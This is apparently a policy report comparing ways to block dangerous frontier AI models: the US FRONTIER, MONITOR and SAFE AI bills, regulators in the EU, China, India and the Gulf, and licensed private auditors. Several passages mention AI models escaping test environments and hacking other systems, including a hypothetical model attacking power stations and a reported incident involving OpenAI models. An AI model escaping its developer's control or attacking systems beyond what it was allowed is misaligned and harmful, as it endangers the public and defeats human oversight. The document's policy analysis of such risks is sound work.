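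Courts that enforce ordinary foreign judgments often refuse to enforce punitive damages. In 1992, Germany's Federal Court of Justice enforced the compensation in a Californian judgment but rejected the punitive damages as contrary to German public policy. Guidance published by China's Supreme People's Court in 2022 lets judges refuse the part of a foreign award that significantly exceeds the actual loss. India directly enforces judgments only from countries on an official list, which does not include the United States, so the winner of an American case must file a new suit in India.

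The EU has a partial substitute for enforcing judgments abroad. Under the new directive, a person injured by a foreign company's defective product can also sue the importer or the company's authorised representative in Europe. A victim with an ordinary claim would not need an American or Chinese court to enforce the judgment, but an importer or representative with few assets could not pay a very large claim.

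The closest existing model for Weil's treaty is the Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, which obliges its members to recognise many of each other's civil judgments. The EU has joined, and the United States has signed but not ratified. Article 10 lets a court refuse any part of a judgment that awards punitive damages beyond the actual loss. In the example, a court using this exception would enforce \$50 million of the award and refuse the \$1 billion that pays for the risk of catastrophe.

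## A federal regulator that can block a dangerous model

A claim for damages can begin only after someone is harmed. Congress is considering bills that would let a federal official act earlier, by suspending a model's training, release or use inside the company that built it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out such a power in detail. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the text grew out of one part of their longer draft, the Great American AI Act.

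Much of the bill deals with published safety plans and independent verification organisations (IVOs), private assessors that the government licenses. Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to stop. No current statute explicitly gives any American official that power.

### One emergency order, step by step

A hypothetical American company has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, which is above the bill's threshold of 10^26. Its engineers already use the model to write code, and customers will get it in two weeks. An IVO finds that the model can break out of its test environment and attack the control systems of power stations. Under the bill, an IVO that sees an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

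The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than \$1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending".

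An attack on power stations would probably qualify. The Hugging Face incident is a harder case, because the known loss was small. The Secretary would have had to show that the same behaviour could foreseeably have caused a far larger loss.

The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Normally the company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem and argue its case. If the Secretary decides there is no time for this, the order takes effect on delivery and comes with a written explanation of why it could not wait.

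| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Officials deliver the provisional order, and the developer must stop |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to rule, if the request came on day 10 |
| 44 | The Secretary issues a final order, just before the provisional one lapses |
| 134 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The hearing takes place inside the Commerce Department, before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chooses. The department must give the developer all the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order, so the developer doesn't have to prove that its model is safe. However, the official who issued the order also decides whether the evidence for it is adequate.

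A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. If the department has published methods for assessing such risks, it must also apply them and attach the results, which gives a cautious department a reason not to publish any. The Secretary can renew the order every 90 days without limit, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary must lift the order if the company removes the danger, and must answer a request to lift it within 14 days.

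No court may review the provisional order until there is a final one, except to hear a claim that the law itself violates the Constitution. A company could therefore lose 45 days of business before a judge looked at the evidence, and if the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, a judge might never see it. The bill's main protection against this is a ban on a second provisional order based on the same facts.

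After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which has to set a timetable within ten days. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The judge can set the order aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or unlawful. Under this standard, judges check the agency's reasoning but don't reweigh all the evidence. The losing side can appeal to the federal appeals court there.

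The fine for breaking an order is up to \$10 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. If the invented company released its model anyway and kept it available for 30 days, it could owe \$300 million. A rich developer might consider a month's lead over its rivals worth that much. Its executives would probably worry more about the criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully breaks an order or directs others to break it.

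An order also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained in substantial part on its outputs. It binds the developer's affiliates and anyone who knowingly works with them. But it can't recover a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from strangers who have already downloaded them, so if a developer plans to publish the weights, the order has to come before release.

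Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far but sees a gap in its coverage. The Secretary who administers it may raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but may not lower it. If a dangerous model took 3 × 10^26 operations to build, and better algorithms let a rival build the same model with a quarter of the computing power, the rival would need only 7.5 × 10^25 operations and the Secretary could not regulate its model. King would let the Secretary lower the threshold as well as raise it, and would prefer to add tests of dangerous abilities as a second trigger for coverage.

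### The bills of December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills that were competing by early December 2026. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act. House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each bill would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July text would have done so on some subjects.

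| Bill | Power over a dangerous model | Who does the evaluating |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Government can block it, but sets no binding safety standards | IVOs |
| MONITOR Act | No release of an advanced model without approval | IVOs |
| SAFE AI Act | Models must meet government standards, and the Secretary can refuse release | Government evaluators inside the companies |

The MONITOR Act requires approval before a developer can release a model, whereas the July FRONTIER text allows release unless the Secretary finds a reason to stop it. If the regulator has too few staff, a dangerous model may get through under FRONTIER because nobody examined it in time, while MONITOR delays harmless models that are waiting for approval.

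The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, because its evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally. In the invented case, they might have found the problem before engineers began working with the model. The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities.

Its liability clause would make developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This closely fits the Hugging Face incident, in which the company was a bystander and OpenAI had not meant its models to attack anyone. The clause also gives the bill a second safeguard if the regulator misses something. In a review of OpenAI's policy blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that liability for severe harm is what would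 give a developer's other duties consequences, and that OpenAI had stated it only as a principle.

The draft's main weakness is its slow start. The Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait at the current pace of AI development.

Supporters of strong rules also disagree about how much to leave to companies. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked Senate leaders, in a letter published by ARI (2026), for mandatory government safety standards and compulsory independent audits. The SAFE AI Act comes close to that request, and the revised FRONTIER Act falls short of it. Another dispute is over which department should hold the power. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch'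 On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill, prompted by the Hugging Face incident, that would give it to the Department of Homeland Security.

### What the executive branch does without a statute

The Commerce Department, through CAISI, already tests frontier models by agreement with developers, and Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*).

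Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public use. On June 26 OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) notes that OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing.

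The wait for GPT-5.6 lasted 12 days, shorter than almost any formal procedure. But no statute required a written finding, a hearing or an end date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration completed its testing framework in August and still had not published it in September. A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models the framework covered. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

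The government also relies on companies' promises. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that six companies signed a joint commitment to internal controls and outside audits at the end of September. They have since agreed to hire auditors by December 31, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

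The James Madison Institute thinks voluntary testing is enough, and worries that officials with coercive power would block models to extract political concessions. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of politics, fears much the same abuse. It imagines an administration that gives one party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holds back a company while approving a rival in which the president's family has invested. These cases are hypothetical, but outsiders would find them hard to detect under an unpublished framework. The two think tanks differ on the remedy. Voluntary testing can show the government that a model is dangerous, but doesn't let it block the model's release if the company disagrees.

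The July FRONTIER text tries to replace the informal system. It makes the emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and it lets developers sue over any other method. That rule covers only this reason, so an official who cited foreign espionage, or a company's unreliability as a military supplier, could still try a different law.

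### Weak points at home

An emergency order depends on the developer being within reach of American law. Congress must also be able to delegate decisions to an agency, the agency needs staff who understand the models and enough independence from the companies it regulates, and courts must be able to overrule the agency. The United States meets the first condition better than any other country, but the others are less secure.

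An agency can't simply rely on an old statute for the power to block a model. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that a system for approving models would therefore need new legislation.

Even with a new statute, the regulator would have less room to interpret it than agencies once had. For forty years, under the 1984 case *Chevron*, federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the law means. Suppose the model in the invented case could attack power stations only after another month of training. The developer would argue that the risk is not yet "impending". A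 judge would now choose the better reading of that word instead of accepting any reasonable one from the Secretary, but would still largely defer to the Secretary on the facts. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by defining "impending" more fully or by expressly leaving its meaning to the Secretary.

Free-speech law is another possible obstacle. Courts have sometimes treated software as speech, beginning with a 1996 ruling for a researcher who wanted to publish encryption code without an export licence. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and expect courts to accept an approval system with fair procedures. In a 1965 case on film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to bear the burden of proof and to get a prompt decision from a judge. The emergency order meets the first requirement, but it's less clear that it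 meets the second, since a provisional order keeps most claims out of court for up to 45 days.

Rulemaking also takes time. The July text gives the regulator 180 days to write three sets of rules, including the licensing rules for IVOs, but each set must go through public notice and comment, which often takes more than a year. Mark and Scher regard the mismatch between the pace of rulemaking and the pace of AI as the largest obstacle to an approval system. Slow rulemaking would affect the emergency power less than MONITOR's licences, because the Secretary could use that power without waiting for the rules.

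Staffing is perhaps the most practical problem. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals of June 2026 an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico quoted by PYMNTS, and blamed the government's failure to hire experts beforehand. The Institute for Security and Technology makes the same point about OpenAI's blueprint, saying that its requirement to test models would bind only as far as CAISI had the people and tools to keep up with every release. It adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

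The July text does little to supply those people. The earlier draft authorised \$100 million a year for CAISI. The July text moves most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but it authorises no money for the office and no special power to hire experts at higher pay. By late July CAISI had also lost two prominent figures, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano.

One line of the definitions creates the Under Secretary's post. The Secretary alone would fill it, whereas the department's other under secretaries must be nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate. This is probably lawful, because the Under Secretary would answer to the Secretary, and the Constitution lets Congress leave junior appointments to the head of a department. But the person who writes the rules would take office without being questioned by senators. The Secretary would have to consult the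 Under Secretary before issuing an emergency order, but could ignore the advice.

The president can in turn fire the Secretary at will, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress probably can't prevent this by giving the power to block models to an independent commission. A president who wants to protect a favoured company, or punish a hostile one, can replace any official who refuses to help. The Commerce Department also exists to promote American business, including AI exports, so one part of the department would have to shut down a product that another part was trying to sell abroad.

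Courts remain the strongest part of the American system. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the Pentagon had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November. American judges do overrule the government on AI, but these decisions came about six or seven months after the dispute began, and two final orders under the FRONTIER Act could begin and end in that time.

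### The same model outside the United States

Now suppose the invented developer offers its model worldwide over the internet. American companies don't generally sell their frontier models in mainland China, so for China, assume a Chinese company built the same model.

| Jurisdiction | Who could issue the order | How fast | Who could overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | European Commission, through its AI Office | Probably weeks or months | The EU's General Court, then the Court of Justice |
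| China | Cyberspace Administration | Within a day | The Administration itself, the State Council or Party leaders; in theory a court |
| India | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Within a day, for access from India | A committee of officials, a High Court or the Supreme Court |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Telecoms regulator for access; ruler or cabinet for anything more | Within a day | Ruler or cabinet; courts to a limited degree |

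Three of the four could therefore probably block the public's access to a model as quickly as the United States could. They differ much more in what the order would stop and in whether a developer could challenge it than in speed.

### The European AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which has supervised providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act since August 2025 and has been able to enforce their duties since August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model, and can obtain access to the model or its source code to do so. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an evaluation with a formal alert. If the results raise serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The fine for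 refusing is up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The hypothetical developer would normally have at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposed a measure. The Commission can shorten or skip that step in an emergency, but it would still need enough evidence to defend its decision, and it had to build the procedure from nothing. An order within a few days is legally possible, but weeks or months seem more likely.

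EU law limits delegation more strictly than American law. In the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the Court of Justice ruled that European institutions may not delegate broad discretion to separate bodies. It relaxed the rule in 2014, when it let the EU's securities regulator ban certain trades in an emergency because the legislation had tightly defined that power. The court might therefore have upheld a separate AI agency with a narrow emergency power. Legislators avoided the question by putting the AI Office inside the Commission, which takes the important decisions itself.

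This arrangement makes the Office less independent than many American proposals assume a regulator will be. It has to support European AI companies as well as supervise them, and it answers to commissioners whom national governments nominate. But no single politician can dismiss its leadership to protect one firm, and the firms with the most capable models are mostly foreign.

The Commission also has more freedom than the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary to decide which models the law covers. It can raise or lower the threshold of 10^25 operations, subject to a veto by Parliament or the member governments, and it can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. These powers would make it easier for the Commission to deal with King's example of a more efficient rival.

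Its remedies apply only within the European market. The Commission could keep the hypothetical model from European customers, but the developer's engineers in California would still use it and could keep training it. If the model escaped from its developer's computers and attacked power stations, a ban on sales in Europe wouldn't protect European power stations.

Whether the Act covers dangerous testing is disputed. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue this exemption covers escapes from test environments. A good counterargument is that the Act obliges providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the models' development, as well as from their sale and use. The mention of development would mean little if everything before release were exempt.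 OpenAI, which already has several models on the European market, would also find it harder to rely on the exemption than a company with none.

A real case may soon test the question. Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, in a story carried by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems.

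A developer could ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul the Commission's decision, and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Suing doesn't suspend the decision, though the General Court's president can suspend it in urgent cases. A full judgment usually takes well over a year. The developer could go to court as soon as the Commission issued a binding decision, unlike a company under a provisional order in the United States.

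### China's Cyberspace Administration

China already requires something like MONITOR's licence. Under the Generative AI Measures of 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this to include most general chatbots. The internet company Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie to invited users in March 2023 but could not open it to the public until the end of August. By the end of 2024 the Administration had registered 302 services.

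Registration mainly checks a model's answers. Under technical guidance from 2024, developers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. Most of the risks listed in the guidance concern forbidden political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing. A model could pass these tests even if it were capable of attacking a power station.

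The 2023 measures also leave a gap for research. They don't apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the engineers in the invented company could work with the unregistered model, as they could under European law. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng. Such standards could close the gap.

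In practice, Chinese officials could stop a dangerous model without a perfect legal basis. The Cyberspace Administration opened a review of the ride-hailing company DiDi in July 2021, two days after its shares began trading in New York. Two days after that, it ordered app stores to remove DiDi's app. A year later it fined the company about 8 billion yuan, roughly \$1.2 billion, and DiDi publicly accepted the decision. Chinese regulators have more power to issue orders than any of the American bills would give a US regulator.

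China's system is much less able to correct a mistaken block than to impose one. A company can ask the Cyberspace Administration of China to reconsider its decision, then turn either to a court or to the State Council, whose ruling is final. A lawsuit doesn't normally suspend the order. The Administration is also the office of a Communist Party commission, so a judge is unlikely to overrule it on national security. If it blocked a safe model by mistake, the developer's best hope would be to persuade another ministry or a senior Party official.

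Other ministries do influence the Administration's rules. Its first draft of the 2023 measures, published that April, required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. The Administration issued the final version with six other agencies, including those responsible for industry, science and economic planning. That version required only effective steps to improve accuracy. The Chinese regulator faces pressure to promote AI when it negotiates with other agencies, whereas an American regulator would face it inside the Commerce Department.

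### India's ministries and guidelines

The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published in November 2025, advise against a separate AI law for now. They propose a coordinating group of ministries and regulators, with a committee of experts to advise it and an AI Safety Institute to do research and testing. None of these bodies could order a developer to withdraw a model.

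The ministry would have to use an older power, section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which lets the central government block public access to online material on grounds such as the security of the state or public order. In an emergency the ministry's top official can issue an interim order without a hearing, but must put it before a committee within 48 hours. The government used section 69A in June 2020 to ban 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok.

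Such an order would do only part of what the American one would. It would cut off ordinary users in India from the invented model's website or app, but the model would keep running on foreign computers, and a determined user could still reach it through a VPN. Section 69A also wasn't written to stop an Indian company from using a model internally.

For two weeks in March 2024, India came close to a licensing system. On March 1, the ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get explicit government permission before offering Indians AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Start-ups and investors protested, and lawyers questioned whether any statute supported the demand. On March 15, before any court had to decide, the ministry replaced the advisory with one that asked for labels but not permission. An American agency that required such permission without a statute would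 probably have lost in court.

In India, a committee of senior officials reviews blocking orders and the courts could overturn one, but judges have tended to side with the government on online blocking. In 2023 the Karnataka High Court rejected Twitter's challenge to a series of orders and made the company pay 5 million rupees in costs. The same ministry also runs the IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises computing power and Indian models, so it too promotes the industry it regulates.

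### Gulf AI authorities

Albous and colleagues found mostly strategies and ethical principles in the Gulf, and neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has built a specialised authority with a statutory procedure for blocking a frontier model. But both governments can block access to almost anything online. The UAE's telecoms regulator has for years kept many internet calling services, including popular foreign ones, from working in the country. Officials could probably cut off the public's access to the invented model within a day.

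Stopping a model that runs on computers inside the country would need a decision from higher up, but it could be just as quick. Abu Dhabi is building some of the largest data centres outside the United States, and state-linked companies own or operate many of the region's facilities. A ruler could turn off a model there without a statute, so the state has more power to do this than an American Secretary of Commerce, who has to make a finding and defend it.

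Abu Dhabi has little separation between regulators and developers. Its Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, created in 2024, sets policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both the council and G42, the country's leading AI company. To block a dangerous model from G42, the council would have to act against its own chairman's company.

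A developer could not count on the courts either. Saudi Arabia has a separate system of administrative courts, the Board of Grievances, which can annul official decisions, and courts in the UAE also hear cases against government bodies. But judges in both countries decline to review acts of sovereignty, which would probably include an order the ruler justified by national security. A foreign company would do better to appeal to the government's wish for investment.

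In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman would oversee both the regulator and the developer. The Saudi Data and AI Authority, which promotes AI and enforces the kingdom's data protection law, reports to him as prime minister. He also chairs the AI company Humain and the sovereign wealth fund that owns it. An order against a Humain model would need at least his consent, and Humain would also take its complaints to him.

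## Licensed private auditors

In the invented emergency, the Secretary of Commerce acted on a private assessor's finding. This division of labour comes from the idea of a regulatory market, in which a government decides what result it wants and licenses private firms to make companies achieve it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first proposed such a market for AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020).

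*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) argues that governments can't write technical rules quickly enough to keep up with AI, and that leaving the rules to industry would let companies decide how much risk the public bears. It proposes that governments choose the goals and a new industry of private regulators develop the methods. For self-driving cars, a government might set a maximum accident rate. Private regulators would get a licence by showing that their methods keep accidents below that rate, and every car company would have to hire one of them. The regulators would compete on price and efficiency but not on safety, because any regulator whose clients had too many accidents could lose its licence.

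For frontier models, Hadfield and Clark suggest starting with the risk that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon. A government expert group would license firms whose tests give high confidence that a model resists the best known methods of misuse. This example is harder than the one about cars, because the government can't wait for biological attacks to happen and count them as it does car accidents. It has to judge the firms' testing methods instead, so it needs some of the technical staff that the private market was supposed to supply. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to recruit experts and pay for serious oversight.

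The scheme assumes that several capable assessors exist, that the government can detect bad work and revoke a licence, and that assessors are independent of both the developer and the state. The scheme also works better if bad assessors lose their reputation or face lawsuits. Four of the five American proposals that Narayanan and colleagues studied took a capable auditing industry for granted.

### Independent verification in the FRONTIER Act

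Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer with more than \$50 million in revenue and at least \$1 billion in AI spending over three years must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it followed its own safety framework. If its revenue exceeds \$5 billion and its AI spending reaches \$10 billion, it must also retain an IVO to judge whether the framework and the safeguards are adequate. A company that followed a weak framework would pass the annual audit but should fail the IVO's assessment.

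The bill counts safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves a lot to judgment. Each would-be IVO proposes its own tests, and the Under Secretary for AI Security must find every element of its plan adequate before granting a licence. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), the sponsors want to use private firms because such firms are more agile than a federal regulator. But a federal agency that has to approve every test may still slow the process down.

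An IVO can see unredacted records and question staff, and its work also covers models the developer uses only internally. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that NetChoice, an industry group, objected to the June draft, arguing that audits could expose trade secrets. The July text lets developers impose confidentiality and security rules, but these must be narrow, and the IVO must disclose any significant limits on its access.

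The IVO reports at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to respond to its recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to judge the response. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report that within a week.

The 72-hour deadline for referring an imminent catastrophic risk starts only when the IVO determines that the risk exists, so a nervous IVO could delay it by continuing to investigate. The bill's section on IVOs sets fines of up to \$1 million a day for developers that withhold access or miss reports. It sets no fine for an IVO that refers a danger too late, whose penalty would be losing its licence.

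Developers do not have to follow an IVO's recommendations. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) criticised the June draft for leaving this unclear. The July text fines a developer that fails to respond to the IVO, but not one that responds by rejecting the advice. Unless the danger is imminent enough for an emergency order, the main pressure on the developer is that it must publish a redacted report within 30 days.

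Lawsuits would put little pressure on IVOs, because the July text makes IVOs almost immune from liability. If an IVO carelessly approved the invented model, and the model then caused \$2 billion of damage to power stations without injuring anyone, the stations' owners could recover nothing from the IVO. If people died, their families would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and the IVO could ask the court to dismiss the case before the families could demand its documents.

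Without the immunity there might be no applicants, because no small testing firm could insure itself against a catastrophe. But Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies of 2008 as a warning, because the agencies were legally shielded from liability for bad ratings and no government body formally supervised them. IVOs would have a supervisor, but the July text authorises no money for the Under Secretary's office. Hadfield and Clark also warn of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose crashes followed years of underfunded federal oversight.

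The duty to hire an IVO also depends on a market for IVOs developing. It begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO able to take a client, so it never begins if nobody qualifies. Under the bill, Congress's audit office would report every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois will try a simpler version. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires annual audits starting January 1, 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits are required of frontier developers that earned more than \$500 million in the previous year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois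 Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

Advocates wanted similar audits in California and New York, but both states dropped the requirement from their laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives auditors about a year and a half to build the expertise the Illinois law needs.

The Illinois audit checks compliance, like the annual audit in the FRONTIER Act, and the auditor needs no licence. The statute requires "demonstrated competence" and generally accepted auditing standards, but it gives no agency explicit power to define them. Bullock thinks Illinois could not run a more elaborate scheme for technology companies based in other states. He regards the Commerce Department's long experience of rulemaking as the main advantage of a federal law.

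### When the developer pays

An auditor that a developer chooses and pays can lose the contract by being strict. Bullock expects that auditors under the Illinois law will compete to cause their clients the least trouble, until only the distant threat of a lawsuit discourages companies from hiring an auditor that will approve anything.

The small number of developers makes auditors more dependent on each client. Hadfield and Clark warn that a competitive market is hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a given type of AI. With five frontier developers and three independent verification organisations (IVOs), for example, two IVOs might have two clients each and the third only one. The third would lose all its income if its client left, and each of the others would lose about half if one client left. The government would also hesitate to revoke an IVO's licence, because the remaining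 IVOs might not have the staff to take over its work.

Supporters of licensing reply that an IVO has more to lose from approving a dangerous model than from annoying a client. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, stresses that the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves unsound. Under the July text, the Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models that the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO shows that it found the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. An IVO that had approved OpenAI's safeguards before the Hugging Face incident would have had to show this to keep its licence.

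*Both eyes open* (2023) supports this approach with a model from evolutionary game theory, in which companies and private regulators copy the most successful strategies. If the government rewards regulators only for catching unsafe companies, thorough inspections teach companies to behave, and regulators then stop investing in better inspections. In the model, it works better to pay regulators by default and withhold the reward when they miss something they should have caught. The rule on revoking licences is similar, but it can work only if somebody discovers the mistake, and, as with Weil's punitive damages, the first visible mistake could be the catastrophe the rule is meant to prevent.

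Rules on conflicts of interest would remove some other temptations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts, limits on selling other services to an audited company, and waiting periods before staff move between auditor and developer. It notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they would examine, so strict rules would shrink the already small pool of auditors. For the annual audits, the July text bans financial interests between auditor and developer, as well as payments that depend on the result. It leaves the conflict rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary.

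Licensing can exclude the worst firms, but a developer can still drop a strict auditor when the contract ends and hire the most lenient licensed one. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests rotating auditors or having someone other than the developer select them, which would address the problem more directly. It also suggests government testing, which would avoid the conflict of interest altogether. The companies that promised the White House to hire auditors by December 31 are choosing them before any federal licence exists.

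### Borrowing another country's auditors

A country without its own assessors could license foreign ones. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators of facial recognition. In their example, Canada licenses all seven, Japan six and the United Arab Emirates four, and a company hires a regulator licensed in the countries where it wants to sell. Each government sets its own standard, and a smaller country benefits from testing methods that a larger market has paid for.

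For India and the Gulf, this would be a cheaper alternative to building a domestic industry. It is less likely to work between the United States and China. For years China refused to let American inspectors examine the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York. It agreed in August 2022, after Congress threatened to delist them. The details of a frontier model's weaknesses would be far more sensitive than a company's accounts.

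Private auditing has failed in all four places, and the table gives one case from each. Three concern company accounts and one concerns medical devices, so they are weak evidence about technical skill in testing AI, but they show who punished a private assessor when its work went wrong.

| Case | Auditor | Main consequence for the auditor | Imposed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP breast implants, exposed in 2010 | TÜV Rheinland | €60 million in provisional damages (2017) | Commercial court in Toulon |
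| Evergrande, accounts for 2019 and 2020 | PwC's mainland Chinese firm | 441 million yuan and a six-month suspension (2024) | Ministry of Finance and securities regulator |
| Satyam, exposed in 2009 | PwC's Indian firms | \$7.5 million (2011); two-year ban (2018), overturned in 2019 | American regulators; Indian securities regulator |
| NMC Health, exposed in 2019 and 2020 | EY's British firm | Lawsuit for about £2 billion | NMC's administrators, in a London court |

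### Notified bodies in the European Union

Europe has run something close to a regulatory market for decades. National governments designate organisations, usually private companies, as "notified bodies" that certify products. A notified body checks whether a product and its maker's quality controls meet the legal requirements, a process called conformity assessment. The manufacturer pays for the assessment and can choose any notified body in the EU designated for that kind of product.

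Under the AI Act, notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. Most other providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. General-purpose models don't go through notified bodies. A voluntary code of practice, which most leading American developers have signed, calls for outside evaluators to test the riskiest models. A developer can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The European Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

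The Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) scandal shows what can go wrong when a manufacturer chooses its own certifier. PIP, a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved its quality system since 1997. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. By the time French officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, several hundred thousand women around the world had the implants. A criminal court in Marseille sentenced the founder to four years in prison in 2013.

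The courts took longer to decide whether TÜV was liable. The commercial court in Toulon found it liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that judgment in 2015, and France's highest civil court reopened the case in 2018. In January 2017, in a separate case, the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 each to 20,000 women. A month later the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, but had to act on signs of a problem. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV had been negligent. TÜV maintained that PIP had deceived it too, and it remained a notified body throughout.

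EU lawmakers responded with more precise duties. A 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to visit each manufacturer of higher-risk devices unannounced at least once every five years. The July FRONTIER text gives an IVO timely access on request, which would let a dishonest developer prepare as PIP did. Europe's courts did provide a way to punish a careless certifier, though it took over a decade. An IVO's victims in the United States would have less recourse.

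### State institutes in China

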